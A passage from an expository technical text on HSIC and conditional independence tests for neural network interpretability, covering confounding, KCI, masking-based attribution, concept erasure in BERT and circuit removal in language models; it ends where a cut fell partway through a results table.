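Penzel and colleagues used conditional tests to track which features a network depends on as it learns. They counted a feature as used if at least two of three tests (conditional HSIC, RCoT and CMIknn) rejected conditional independence. CMIknn estimates conditional mutual information from the distances between neighbouring observations. It generates its null distribution by exchanging values between observations with similar values of the conditioning variable. Conditional HSIC and CMIknn are slow on large samples, so the researchers ran both on 1,000 random observations.

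In the first task, each example was a list of 100 random numbers between 0 and 1. In one of the two classes, either the first or the last number had its sign reversed, so only these two numbers were informative. The share of numbers that counted as used fell from 0.26 at the start of training to 0.02 at the end, when only the two informative ones remained. Partway through training, the network used three numbers and was about as accurate as a linear classifier, at 87%.

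The fall shows that the network's output came to depend mainly on two inputs. The starting value is harder to interpret because the tests missed dependencies too weak to detect with the available sample. A network with nearly random weights responds at least slightly to every input, so the true share at the start was probably close to 1.

The second task was to distinguish handwritten threes from eights. The features were the image's distances from 20 prototype images, ten of digits and ten of clothes. CMIknn rejected conditional independence for nearly all of these features throughout training. Penzel and colleagues treat this as a failure of CMIknn, which the other two tests could outvote. Late in training, the network depended mostly on the distances from the three, the eight and, unexpectedly, the six. Penzel and colleagues suggest that they may have stopped training too early, but confounding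 is another possible explanation, because all 20 distances come from the same image. Among images of the same digit, for example, thicker strokes could change several distances at once.

A majority vote can protect against errors confined to one test, but not against confounding, because a good test should detect the dependence between the output and the identification number. The vote also has no guaranteed error rate, since all the tests use the same kind of data and can fail together.

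### Holding a continuous variable fixed

If object size is a suspected confounder, a researcher can divide the pictures into size groups and shuffle heights within each group. Size still varies somewhat inside a group, however, and this variation can produce dependence on its own. Suppose that size is uniformly distributed, and that a unit's activation and the object's height each equal the size plus independent noise of the same variance. The activation and height are then independent given the exact size. With k equally wide size groups, a correlation of 1/(1 + k²) remains within the groups, and a linear test at level 0.05 has the following false rejection rates:

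| Size groups | Remaining correlation | 500 pictures | 50,000 pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | > 0.99 | > 0.99 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.61 | > 0.99 |
| 5 | 0.04 | 0.14 | > 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.60 |

More pictures make the problem worse unless the groups also become narrower. But narrower groups contain fewer pictures, and with several confounders most groups would be nearly empty.

*Kernel-based Conditional Independence Test and Application in Causal Discovery* (2012) introduced a test that avoids grouping, known as KCI. Let C(s) be the cross-covariance operator for pictures whose object has size s. If the layer and the height are independent given size, C(s) is zero for every s. He, Pogodin and colleagues (2025), in *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice*, write the measure behind the test as:

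KCI = E[m(S, S′) · ⟨C(S), C(S′)⟩]

S and S′ are the object sizes in two independent pictures, and m is a kernel that scores how similar they are. With suitable kernels, including the Gaussian, KCI is zero only under conditional independence. In practice, the test has four steps:

1. Use regression to predict the features of the representation from size, and the features of the height from size.
2. Subtract the predictions. Fill one table with the inner products between the remaining features of the representation for each pair of pictures, and another with those for height.
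3. Multiply the two tables entry by entry with a third that contains the similarities in size, and average over all pairs of different pictures.
4. Compare the result with an approximate null distribution. Shuffling the heights would also break their link to size, so the test uses the limiting distribution, a weighted sum of chi-squared variables, or a simulation based on random multipliers.

The kernel m determines whether dependencies at different sizes can cancel. Suppose a unit's activation rises with height for large objects and falls with height for small ones. If m treats all sizes as equal, the positive and negative covariances may average to zero. A narrower kernel keeps them separate, but one that is too narrow makes the estimate noisy, as in ordinary HSIC.

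Exact KCI takes time proportional to n³. RCoT replaces the long feature lists with a few random Fourier features and uses linear regression, so its running time is proportional to n. Penzel and colleagues used five random features for each of the two variables they were testing and 25 for the label.

Behnam and Wang (2026) use a simpler conditional HSIC in *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*. They predict the two variables themselves from the conditioning variable, subtract the predictions and apply ordinary HSIC to the residuals. This works if, as they assume, the conditioning variable only shifts the other two by a predictable amount and doesn't affect the remaining noise.

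*The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* (Shah and Peters, 2018) gives a counterexample that shows what happens if the assumption is false. It multiplies a standard normal variable S by each of two independent standard normal noises, which produces two variables that are independent given S. Both have an average of zero at every value of S, so regressing them on S removes nothing. But both tend to be far from zero when S is, so their squares have a correlation of 0.25, and HSIC with Gaussian kernels will reject independence in a large enough sample. KCI also predicts non-linear features, such as the squares, from S, so it avoids this error if its regressions are accurate.

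### No test is valid for every distribution

Shah and Peters prove that the difficulty with continuous confounders is unavoidable. If a test rejects with probability at most 0.05 for every continuous distribution under which the variables are conditionally independent, then its power is also at most 0.05 for every continuous distribution under which they are conditionally dependent, at any sample size. Such a test does no better than rejecting at random 5% of the time.

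A continuous variable can contain information in digits that no realistic sample would reveal. If a layer depends on height when size is fixed, we could change each recorded size from its thirtieth decimal place onwards so that those digits spell out the object's height. Anyone who knows the exact altered size then also knows the height, and the layer can't provide any further information about it. The layer and the height are therefore conditionally independent given the altered size, apart from rounding. An ordinary test can't distinguish the altered data from the original, so if it rarely rejects conditional independence in the altered data, it must also rarely reject it in the original data, where rejection would be correct.

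He and colleagues give a similar example in which the thirtieth decimal place of one variable influences two others. An analyst who doesn't know to look there would find that the two appear dependent and that the first variable, the confounder, seems irrelevant.

Ordinary permutation tests of independence don't have this problem. The theorem doesn't apply if the conditioning variable has only a few possible values. Shah and Peters point out that a researcher can then run an ordinary test at each value and combine the results. For the image classifier, conditioning on object type is therefore statistically sound, while conditioning on size requires assumptions about how size affects the layer and the height.

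Shah and Peters' generalised covariance measure makes these assumptions easier to judge. It predicts each variable from the confounder with any regression method, then tests whether the residuals are correlated. When the two variables are single numbers, the test's validity depends mainly on the product of the two regressions' mean squared errors, which must shrink faster than 1/n. The test can miss a dependence whose covariance averages to zero over the confounder, as in the example of large and small objects. He et al. show that the test is nearly a special case of KCI with simple kernels.

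### Why kernel tests reject too often

Hidden decimal places are unlikely to explain why conditional tests fail on ordinary data. He et al. trace KCI's failures to errors in its regressions. They prove that if the average features at every value of the confounder were known exactly, KCI could be valid at any sample size and still detect any fixed dependence as the sample grows. In practice, KCI estimates these averages by regression, with errors that vary with the confounder. If the errors for the layer and for the height vary together with size, the residuals are dependent even when the layer and the height are independent given size.

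Grouping by size was a crude regression of this kind, and a more accurate one can fail in the same way. If the regression errors stay fixed while the test sample grows, KCI approaches a positive constant but its rejection threshold shrinks in proportion to 1/n, so the test almost always rejects in a large enough sample. Using separate pictures for the regression and the test does not solve this, because both regressions can still make smooth errors at the same sizes.

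In one experiment with a multidimensional confounder, the test's false rejection rate was 0.21 instead of the intended 0.05 when the same coordinates of the confounder determined both the variables' averages and the dependence the test was designed to detect. The rate was 0.10 when the averages and the dependence were determined by different coordinates.

Choosing the kernel m to make KCI more powerful can also increase false rejections. Earlier versions of KCI often reused a kernel that was good for regression, which can be a poor choice for detecting dependence. He and colleagues instead choose the bandwidth of m to maximise estimated power, as Xu and colleagues did for ordinary HSIC. This helps when a dependence exists, but when none exists it can select the bandwidth at which the regression errors look most like a dependence. False rejections rose sharply at some bandwidths with 200 training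 observations but stayed under control with 1,000. A permutation test prevents such false rejections in ordinary HSIC, but KCI has no equivalent safeguard.

### Knowing the conditional distribution

A conditional test can be valid if the researcher knows how one of the variables is distributed given the confounder. The researcher then builds the null distribution by drawing new values of that variable from this conditional distribution instead of shuffling the old ones. For example, if the variable is height and the confounder is size, each object gets a new height drawn from the distribution of heights for objects of its size. A researcher who sets the heights at random knows this distribution exactly. For ordinary photographs, the researcher has to estimate it, and errors in the estimate can again cause false rejections.

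*I Bet You Did Not Mean That* (2024) uses this approach to test whether a model's predictions depend on concepts that people can name. It defines three null hypotheses. The global hypothesis is that the prediction is independent of the concept. The global conditional hypothesis is that the two are independent given the other concepts, and the local conditional hypothesis applies the same idea to a single input. Sampling a concept given a few others is much easier than sampling pixels, since an image may have more than 100,000 of them.

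The method uses a betting game in which a gambler starts with one unit of money and repeatedly bets that the real data can be told apart from data with newly drawn concept values. If the null hypothesis is true, the game is fair, and the probability of ever reaching 20 units is at most 1/20. The researcher can therefore check after every bet and reject the hypothesis at level 0.05 as soon as the gambler has 20 units. An ordinary permutation test doesn't allow this kind of early stopping. The method also ranks the concepts by importance.

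Simnacher, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Nonparametric Conditional Independence Tests for Images*, use network representations to test whether an image is related to a single number. A network first turns each brain scan into a vector. A conditional test such as RCoT or CMIknn then checks whether the vector and a behavioural trait are dependent, given a list of confounders. As with a learned kernel, the network must not learn from the pairing of scans and traits in the test data. Using scans from a large British health database, they tested several links between brain structure and personality on which earlier studies had been inconclusive, and found no evidence for them. If the vector and the trait were dependent, the scan and the trait would be too, but this would not show that the network had learned the trait for its own task.

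### Conditioning on other units or other concepts

What a test measures depends on what it holds fixed. *Localizing Predictive Concepts Encoded in Neural Representations via Hierarchical Testing* (2026) holds the rest of the layer fixed to test whether a group of units carries information about the network's prediction target that the remaining units lack. If two units are nearly identical, each adds almost no information to the other, so testing them one at a time would miss both. The method therefore arranges the units in a tree, with strongly correlated units close together. It tests the whole layer first and moves to smaller groups only if the larger group passes.

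For a group that contains a share q of the units, the method requires a p-value of at most 0.05q. In a layer of 512 units, the threshold is 0.05 for the whole layer and about 0.0001 for a single unit. If each test is valid, the probability of any false rejection in the tree is at most 0.05. The tests use the generalised covariance measure instead of HSIC, so their validity depends on how accurate the regressions are. The paper applies the method to a network that predicts the activity of DNA in zebrafish embryos and finds groups of units that respond to known regulatory sequences.

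*ICON decomposition* estimates what share of a layer's variance each concept explains, holding fixed the other concepts and the outcome that the network predicts. It doesn't test independence. Where several concepts could explain the same variance, it assigns that variance to the strongest one. It also reports the share that no concept explains. If this share is large, an important concept may be missing from the list, or the layer may represent a listed concept in a non-linear way that the method can't capture.

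Simulated images allowed these estimates to be compared with the effects of real interventions. As the correlation between irrelevant and relevant concepts rose from 0 to 0.6, linear probes' importance estimates for the irrelevant concepts grew by a factor of 8 to 12, compared with at most 1.2 for ICON. ICON was also more accurate than seven alternatives on two internal layers, although a standard regression method was slightly better on the final output.

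A second experiment used a skin cancer classifier trained on images without a certain microscope artefact. The researchers inserted the artefact into test images so that its correlation with melanoma ranged from 0.30 to 0.94. In the last two layers, ICON always gave the artefact an importance below 1%, while the importance given by a linear probe rose to as much as 12%. In early layers, ICON detected the artefact even though the classifier had not learned to use it, because those layers still represented much of the image's content. A layer can therefore depend on a variable that does not affect the classifier's decision.

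### Two networks with the same input

When a researcher compares the layers of two networks on the same images, the images are a common cause of the activations in both. In *Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes*, Manna and Sett (2024) trained networks to recognise tuberculosis and pneumonia in chest X-rays, once in the ordinary way and once with a method that adds noise to protect the privacy of patients in the training data. They used HSIC with the gamma approximation to test whether matching layers of the two networks were independent, and rejected independence for at least 90% of the layers. They took this as a sign that the representations were similar enough to compare further.

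The result provides little information about the effect of private training. Both representations are computed from the same X-ray, so they could be dependent even if the two networks had learned entirely different things. Dependence could arise just because both networks respond to the brightness of the image. The data also came from several collections, with all the tuberculosis cases from one and all the pneumonia cases from another. Any visible difference between the collections could affect both networks.

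Manna and Sett correct for a related problem with CKA, citing a finding that similarities between the inputs can produce high CKA values even for two random networks, but they do not apply a similar correction to the HSIC test. They also measured how sensitive each network's output was to its layers, using only X-rays on which the two networks agreed. They rejected independence between the two networks' sensitivities for at most 7% of the layers and concluded that the sensitivities were independent, although both depend on the same X-ray.

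The private and ordinary networks might have similar representations only because they receive the same X-rays. To check this, we could replace the private network with an untrained one, or one trained on a different task, and measure HSIC or CKA again on the same X-rays. If the value were just as large, the shared input could explain all of the original similarity. Conditioning on the X-ray would not help, because both representations are constant once the image is fixed, and constants are always independent.

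## What is learned by setting the input variable at random?

Researchers who place objects at random heights in pictures don't need a list of confounders. The layer's representation Z depends only on the height V and everything else in the picture, W, which includes the object's type, its size and the background. If a random number generator sets V, V is independent of W. Pictures with the object at height 0.2 therefore have the same distribution of types, sizes and backgrounds as pictures with it at 0.8. If their representations are distributed differently, the difference in height must be the cause.

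In photographs of cows, a unit that responds to a cow's size also depends on the cow's vertical position. If we paste cows of various sizes at random vertical positions, that dependence disappears. We can then test for dependence with an ordinary permutation test, which avoids the regressions that make conditional tests on observed data unreliable.

A detected dependence can come from anything the edit changes. A cow pasted low in the picture covers more grass than one pasted in the sky, so a unit that responds to visible grass will depend on the cow's vertical position. Moving the cow does change the unit's response, but only by changing how much grass is visible.

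The test also misses some effects. Suppose coin flips decide whether the object is in the upper or lower half of the image and whether the background is light or dark. A unit is active only when the object is high on a light background or low on a dark one. Moving the object to the other half always switches the unit on or off. But the unit is active half the time in either position, so its HSIC with position is zero. Detecting this effect requires testing each background separately or testing position and background together.

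### Masking patches of one picture

*Making Sense of Dependence*, by Novello, Fel and Vigouroux, applies random assignment to the parts of a single picture. The aim is attribution, which means scoring how much each part matters for the model's output. The method works as follows:

1. Divide the picture into a 7 by 7 grid. For each mask, flip a coin for each of the 49 patches to decide whether it stays visible or turns black.
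2. Run the model on every masked picture and record the output, such as the score for "cat".
3. For each patch, compute HSIC between its coin flips and the outputs.
4. Rank the patches by HSIC and interpolate the 49 values to make a heatmap.

The coin flips use the same-or-different kernel, and the output uses a Gaussian kernel with a median bandwidth. Since each patch is visible half the time, the earlier formula for a binary variable applies with p = ½, so HSIC is one-eighth of the squared distance between the mean embeddings of the outputs with the patch visible and with it black. A patch can therefore rank highly by changing the average score or how much the score varies.

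Hiding one patch at a time can miss important parts of an image. If one visible eye of a cat is enough for a network, hiding either eye alone changes little. Random masks also black out the other eye half the time, and the effect of hiding the first eye then appears.

Every model run provides data on all 49 patches, so p runs are enough for the whole heatmap. A common estimator of Sobol indices, which measure importance by shares of the output's variance, needs p(d + 2) runs for d patches to converge at the same rate, which is 51 times as many for 49 patches. One could also apply the method to a layer by using the layer's representation in place of the output.

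### Patches that act together

Novello and colleagues also score pairs of patches. Let s be 1 if a patch is visible and −1 if it is black. For patches i and j, their kernel compares two masks as follows:

k = (1 + ½ sᵢsᵢ′)(1 + ½ sⱼsⱼ′) = 1 + ½ sᵢsᵢ′ + ½ sⱼsⱼ′ + ¼ (sᵢsⱼ)(sᵢ′sⱼ′)

Centring removes the constant term, 1. The next two terms give the HSIC of each patch alone. The last term gives the interaction, which compares the outputs when both patches are visible or both are black with the outputs when only one is visible. Subtracting the two single-patch values from the pair's HSIC therefore leaves exactly the interaction.

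For example, with a linear kernel on the output, if the score is 1 when exactly one of two patches is visible and 0 otherwise, each patch alone has an HSIC of 0 and the interaction is 1/16. If the score is 1 only when both are visible, each patch alone has an HSIC of 1/32 and the interaction is 1/64.

An ordinary Gaussian kernel on the pair doesn't separate these terms. Novello and colleagues showed this with three inputs, where the first acted independently and the other two mattered only in combination. Subtracting the single-input values gave about −0.004 for both pairs that included the first input, although a squared norm cannot be negative. With a kernel that separates the terms, these pairs scored almost zero and the interacting pair scored 0.0008.

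The Gaussian kernel on the output can also produce an interaction between patches whose effects on the score are additive. Suppose the score is the number of visible patches out of two. With the median bandwidth of 1, each patch has an HSIC of 0.054, but the interaction is 0.022 instead of zero. This happens because the kernel uses non-linear functions of the score, and effects that are additive on the score aren't additive on those functions. Variation from the other 47 patches should make this artefact smaller, and a linear kernel on the output would remove it.

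In a picture of a puma, the strongest interaction was between the left and right whiskers. It scored 9.2, while the most important single patch, around the eye and forehead, scored 8.2. The largest interaction may be partly due to chance, because a grid of 49 patches has 1,176 pairs. Novello and colleagues also chose their examples from pictures with clear interactions.

### Speed and accuracy

The 2022 experiments used 1,000 ImageNet photographs and four convolutional networks. Deletion blackens the highest-ranked pixels first and measures how fast the class score falls, so lower values are better. Insertion starts from a black picture and restores the highest-ranked pixels first, so higher values are better. The results for one network, ResNet50, were:

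| Method | Deletion | Insertion | Seconds per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| HSIC, 764 model calls | 0.106 | 0.470 | 0.96 |
| HSIC, 1,536 model calls | 0.105 | 0.481 | 1.67 |
| RISE | 0.114 | 0.554 | 8.43 |
| Sobol indices | 0.121 | 0.370 | 5.25 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.185 | 0.480 | 4.10 |
| LIME | 0.186 | 0.472 | 6.48 |

Among the tested methods that need only the model's outputs, HSIC had the best Deletion score and RISE the best Insertion score on all four networks. On two of the networks, a method that also used gradients had a better Deletion score than HSIC. Novello and colleagues suggest that sharp heatmaps like theirs score better on Deletion, while more diffuse ones like RISE's score better on Insertion.

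They also measured how many model calls each method needs before its heatmap settles. For each of 100 ImageNet photographs, they made one reference heatmap per method (HSIC, RISE and Sobol indices) with 13,000 calls, then checked how closely heatmaps made with fewer calls matched the reference's ranking. HSIC approached its reference with far fewer calls than the other two. In a separate test on an object detector, HSIC used 764 calls and took 34 seconds per picture, while Kernel SHAP and a version of RISE each used 5,000 calls and took 192 and 155 seconds. HSIC had the best Insertion score of the three but the worst Deletion score.

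Later methods search for a good set of regions instead of scoring each patch over random masks. In examples with pictures of faces, *Less is More* (2024) reports higher Insertion scores than HSIC attribution. *Less is More* (2025), a different paper with the same main title, adds regions one at a time and evaluates each together with those already chosen. With 49 regions, it needs up to 1,660 model queries, slightly more than the larger HSIC version. Its search gives higher scores to regions that produce a strong response when revealed and weaken the response when removed. Insertion and Deletion measure nearly the same thing, so good scores on them partly result from the search's design.

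Researchers also use HSIC attribution to check other heatmaps. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) scores how well people's clicks on a picture match a model's RISE heatmap. The peaks of HSIC heatmaps scored highly on the RISE maps, with medians between 0.889 and 0.949. When people's clicks were scored against HSIC maps instead, the ranking of six models correlated with the RISE ranking at 0.714. With only six models, the p-value was 0.111, so this is weak evidence that the choice of method doesn't matter.

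### Black squares and missing p-values

About half of each masked picture is black, and the networks were not trained on such pictures. Novello and colleagues criticise Insertion for starting from a black picture, far from the original, but their own masks raise a similar concern. HSIC measures the effect of blackening a patch in a picture that is already partly black, which may differ from the patch's role in the intact picture. If a patch is black in the original picture, masking it changes nothing and its true HSIC is zero, even if the network relies on the black object there. Masking with grey or a blurred copy could rank the patches differently.

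The heatmap ranks the patches but does not show which have a significant effect. Even if the output varied at random, independently of the picture, the biased estimator would give positive values on average and some patch would rank first. Shuffling the outputs among the masks would provide p-values without further model calls. Recording the largest HSIC across all 49 patches in each shuffle would correct for the number of tests, as it did for the 32 layers. Enough masks can make even a tiny effect significant, as can very large samples of pictures.

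### Editing a property

Masks can't change an object's colour or rotation. Penzel and colleagues studied such properties with conditional tests, but cautioned that these tests cannot show whether changing a feature would change the prediction. Penzel and Denzler (2025) later tested this directly in *Towards Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients*. They changed one property of a picture in small steps and recorded the network's output at each step. Their score is the average size of the change in output per step, and they used 10,000 shuffles to test whether the change is systematic. The method doesn't use HSIC or assign the steps at random, but it keeps the original picture fixed.

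One experiment compared three networks, the first trained on dark cats and light dogs, the second on light cats and dark dogs, and the third on ordinary pictures. An image-editing model then darkened a dog's fur. Both networks trained on biased data changed their prediction during the edit, while the third did not. Yet the scores for fur colour were similar, at 0.0109 and 0.0110 for the biased networks and 0.0099 for the unbiased one. Changing the background gave much lower scores, between 0.00006 and 0.0006, but these were also significant at level 0.01.

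Penzel and Denzler pasted colourful patches onto pictures of melanomas. In an image archive used for training, such patches appear mainly beside harmless moles. A ResNet18 trained on pictures with this bias had an average score of 0.0053, compared with 0.0006 for one trained without it. The biased network came to classify the melanomas as harmless. Earlier tests by Penzel and colleagues, on different networks, also found that predictions depended on these patches when the diagnosis was fixed.

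An editing model can introduce new confounding if darkening the fur also changes the animal's shape or the lighting. Penzel and Denzler recommend inspecting the edited pictures and report cases where the edit failed. In another experiment, they photographed toy animals on a turntable instead of using an editing model. The image-text model CLIP matched each toy with its correct description best when the toy was seen from the side.

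### When an intervention should make features independent

Randomising a variable also makes it independent of its usual causes. Sreekumar and Boddeti (2025), in *Incorporating Interventional Independence Improves Robustness against Interventional Distribution Shift*, used this to check whether a network keeps two properties separate. They generated points in a windmill pattern, where one binary variable, A, determined the blade and another, B, the distance from the centre. B normally equalled A, but under intervention a fair coin set B, which made the two independent.

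The training set had 40,000 points, of which only 400 came from the intervention. A network learned one representation for predicting A and another for predicting B. If each contained information only about its own variable, the two should be independent on the intervention data. Sreekumar and Boddeti measured their dependence there with normalised HSIC:

| Training | Normalised HSIC | Accuracy on A, ordinary data | Accuracy on A, intervention data |
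|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.786 | 99.97% | 58.56% |
| Equal weight for intervention data | 0.537 | 93.24% | 68.65% |

Accuracy on B stayed close to 100% in every case. The curved boundary between the two values of A is harder to learn than the boundary for B, so the network apparently used B to predict A, a shortcut that fails once B no longer follows A.

The rank correlation between normalised HSIC and the relative drop in accuracy was 0.81 across networks with one to six hidden layers, and 0.86 in an experiment on photographs of faces with smiling and gender as the two variables. Every windmill network with a large drop had strongly dependent representations, but some networks with strong dependence had only a small drop. This may be because both representations come from the same point, so noise in its position can make them dependent even if neither contains information about the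 other's variable. Testing the representation for A directly against B would avoid this problem.

Sreekumar and Boddeti then added a training penalty on normalised HSIC between the representations, applied only to intervention data. With the two kinds of data weighted equally, accuracy on A under intervention rose from 70.2% to 78.4% when 1% of the training data came from the intervention, and from 73.7% to 88.5% when half did. The method also rewards each representation for depending on its own label, so the penalty may not explain the whole improvement. The method requires knowing which variable the intervention changed and what normally causes that variable.

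### Carrying information and using it

Setting height at random can show that height affects a layer, but not that the layer's encoding of height affects the output. Suppose one unit encodes the object's height but no later layer uses it, while another unit responds to visible grass and influences the output. Moving the object changes the visible grass, so both units and the output change. HSIC tests would correctly detect that height affects both the layer and the output, but changing only the height unit's activation would leave the output unchanged.

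To answer the second question, a researcher has to change the record inside the network while keeping the input fixed. One method is activation patching, which copies activations from a run on one picture into a run on another. Huang and Chang (2025) used it in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* on a vision transformer trained to count black shapes. The network has a vector, called a token, for each patch of the picture, and a separate class token that it uses to produce its answer.

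Linear probes predicted the count from the class token with over 90% accuracy by the middle layers. But replacing the class token for a picture of one shape with the token for a picture of two shapes changed the network's answer only when done in the final layers. Huang and Chang suggest that the network is still adding information to the class token in the middle layers, which would reduce the effect of replacing it there.

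In the final layers, probes could also read the count from the tokens at the shapes' positions with over 90% accuracy, but copying those tokens had no effect on the answer. In the middle layers, probes read the count poorly from these tokens, yet copying the token of a shape present in both pictures could change the answer from one to two. The probes might have missed a count stored there in a non-linear form. Huang and Chang checked these patterns on 20 pairs of pictures in one network, so other networks may behave differently.

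Another method removes the record instead of replacing it. According to *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026), Elazar and colleagues removed linguistic properties from a model's representations and found that probe accuracy did not correlate with a property's importance for the task. As a control, they removed the same number of randomly chosen directions, since any large change to a representation can disrupt the output. For object height, an HSIC test could check whether the representation still depends on height after the removal. Comparing the network's outputs before and after would then show whether the removal changed them.

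The edit also has to be selective. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) requires it to change the targeted information without broadly damaging the rest. If removing information about height also removes information about size, a change in the output could come from either loss. Edited activations may also be unlike any the network normally produces, just as masked pictures are unlike its training pictures.

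*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) compares feature removals of equal size. Removing features that both a probe and the model relied on flipped the model's output substantially more often than removing random features or features that only the probe relied on.

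## What does it mean when the test finds no dependence?

When an HSIC test doesn't reject independence, the researcher has found no clear sign of dependence in one sample, with one pair of kernels. This is evidence of independence only if the test would probably have detected a dependence large enough to matter.

Suppose a unit's correlation with object height is either 0 or 0.1. If it is 0, a test at level 0.05 fails to reject with probability 0.95. If it is 0.1, the probability of not rejecting is 1 minus the power, which depends on the number of pictures:

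| Pictures | No rejection if correlation is 0 | No rejection if correlation is 0.1 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 1.07 |
| 500 | 0.95 | 0.39 | 2.4 |
| 5,000 | 0.95 | < 0.01 | > 95 |

With 50 pictures, the test fails to reject independence almost as often when the correlation is 0.1 as when the variables are independent, so a failure to reject hardly favours either. With 5,000 pictures, a failure to reject is strong evidence against a correlation of 0.1, though not against one of 0.01. A large p-value adds little evidence for independence, because p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 under independence and, if power is low, almost evenly under dependence too.

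*A simpler condition for consistency of a kernel independence test* (Gretton, 2015) showed that the HSIC test is consistent if each of the two kernels is characteristic for its own variable. Consistency concerns only what happens as the sample grows, so the test can still miss dependence in a finite sample.

Researchers often want the test not to reject independence. *Quantization-based LHS for dependent inputs* (2024), which analyses environmental models, describes HSIC as mainly of interest for finding inputs that do not affect the output. Reimers and colleagues concluded from 120 bird photographs that a classifier ignored certain markings. But with that many photographs, even a linear test at level 0.05 has 80% power only if the correlation is at least about 0.26.

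### Erasing dialect from BERT

Concept erasure removes one property from a representation while keeping the rest. In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham do this with an autoencoder. The encoder turns a text's representation into a code of 512 numbers, and the decoder is trained to reconstruct the original representation from the code and the concept label. Because the decoder receives the label separately, the code can omit it without making the reconstruction worse. Training minimizes the reconstruction error plus a multiple of the HSIC between code and label, which penalizes the encoder for keeping label information in the code.

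If the reconstruction is perfect and the code is exactly independent of the label, the code provably keeps everything in the representation except the concept. The proof assumes that the concept is independent of the other information in the text. Training on a finite sample guarantees neither perfect reconstruction nor exact independence, so the researchers tested for independence on texts not used for training.

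The texts were tweets, labelled as African-American English or Standard American English. The researchers treat this label as a proxy for race. For each sample size, they drew 20 subsamples with no texts in common and ran a permutation test on each, with 500 shuffles and a level of 0.05. They used a Gaussian kernel on the codes and the same-or-different kernel on the labels. The test rejected independence in this many of the 20 subsamples:

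| Texts per subsample | Original BERT, either dataset | After erasure, DIAL-MENTION | After erasure, DIAL-SENTIMENT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 2,000 | 20 | 4 | 4 |
| 5,000 | 20 | 13 | 10 |

If the codes were independent of dialect, we would expect about one rejection in 20 tests. There would be no rejections 36% of the time, so the results with 1,000 texts are consistent with independence. Four or more rejections would occur 1.6% of the time, and ten or more about once in 90 million. We therefore reject independence on both datasets based on the results with 5,000 texts.

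A single weak dependence can explain all three rows. The ratio of HSIC to its chance variation under independence grows in proportion to the number of texts. If that variation is roughly normal, a power of 0.65 with 5,000 texts implies a power of about 0.20 with 2,000 and 0.11 with 1,000. In 20 tests at each of the two smaller sizes, we would then expect about 4 and 2 rejections on DIAL-MENTION, and the test produced 4 and 0. With a power of 0.11, 20 tests would produce no rejections about 10% of the time. By the same calculation, a test with 10,000 texts would reject almost every time.

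The researchers conclude that the remaining dependence takes thousands of samples to detect, and the table supports this. Someone who had seen only the first row could have reported complete erasure.

They also estimated how much dependence remained. HSIC fell by a factor of at least 84 on DIAL-MENTION and 67 on DIAL-SENTIMENT. These figures are cautious because they compare the upper 90% bootstrap limit for the erased codes with the lower limit for the original representations. HSIC adds up squared covariances, so if the dependence were a single linear correlation and the variances stayed the same, a fall in HSIC by a factor of 84 would mean the correlation fell by a factor of only about 9.

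### Testing with a different kernel

The encoder was trained to reduce HSIC with a Gaussian kernel on the code, and the permutation test also used a Gaussian kernel. Training removes the dependence that this kind of kernel detects easily, so any that remains is likely to be dependence it detects poorly. The test may therefore miss it and make the method look more successful than it is.

An encoder can reduce HSIC without removing any information. Suppose one of the code's 512 coordinates is 1 for one dialect and −1 for the other, and the encoder multiplies this coordinate by 0.05. The other coordinates still determine the bandwidth, so HSIC falls by a factor of about 400. A classifier that uses only this coordinate still identifies the dialect every time. Standardising the coordinates before the test would reverse the shrinkage and reveal the dependence.

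*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* contains a proof based on a similar idea. With a fixed bandwidth, multiplying the whole code by a number close to zero can bring HSIC as close to zero as we like without changing mutual information. The researchers prevent the encoder from shrinking the whole code during training by scaling every code to the same length before computing HSIC, but the encoder could still shrink one coordinate relative to the others.

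The researchers also trained several kinds of classifier to recover the dialect from the erased codes. On DIAL-SENTIMENT, three additional kinds all came within one percentage point of 63.1%, the accuracy of always guessing the more common dialect. On DIAL-MENTION, where guessing gives 50.1%, a neural network reached 52.9% and a support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel reached 56.0%. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which predicts the dialect of the most similar training examples, reached 57.3%. It can use patterns at small distances that a Gaussian kernel with a median bandwidth averages away.

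For two equally common dialects, an accuracy of 57.3% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.15 between the predicted and true labels. A test of that correlation on 1,000 new texts would reject independence more than 99% of the time, whereas the HSIC test rejected it in none of the 20 subsamples of that size. The comparison is inexact because the classifier needed additional training texts and it is unclear from the paper whether both results come from the same trained encoder. But it suggests the choice of test mattered as much as the number of texts.

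A second test could use a much smaller bandwidth, standardised coordinates, or a kernel learned on separate texts. The usual correction for trying several kernels lowers the power of each test, which makes the desired result easier to obtain when the aim is to show that a dependence is absent. The power calculation has to include this correction.

### Removing a circuit from a language model

A transformer language model can be drawn as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and feed-forward layers, and whose edges each carry the output of one node to the input of another. A circuit is a set of edges that connects the model's input to its output. To remove a circuit, researchers run the model with substitute values on the circuit's edges, either zeros or activations from an altered input. For the sentence "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19", the altered input might have 1901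 instead of 1973, so that almost any two digits would correctly complete the final year.

For each circuit, Shi and colleagues tested the null hypothesis that the remaining model's score is independent of the full model's. A rejection counts against the circuit, because it suggests that some relevant information remains after the circuit is gone. The HSIC values and p-values for the six circuits were:

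| Circuit | Task | HSIC | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | Continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text | 0.001 | 0.669 |
| Indirect object | Name the person who receives something | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| Docstring | Give the next variable name in a program's documentation | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| Greater-than | Complete a year later than a given one | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Compiled (two circuits) | Reverse a sequence, or count the share of a symbol | 0.000 | 1.000 |

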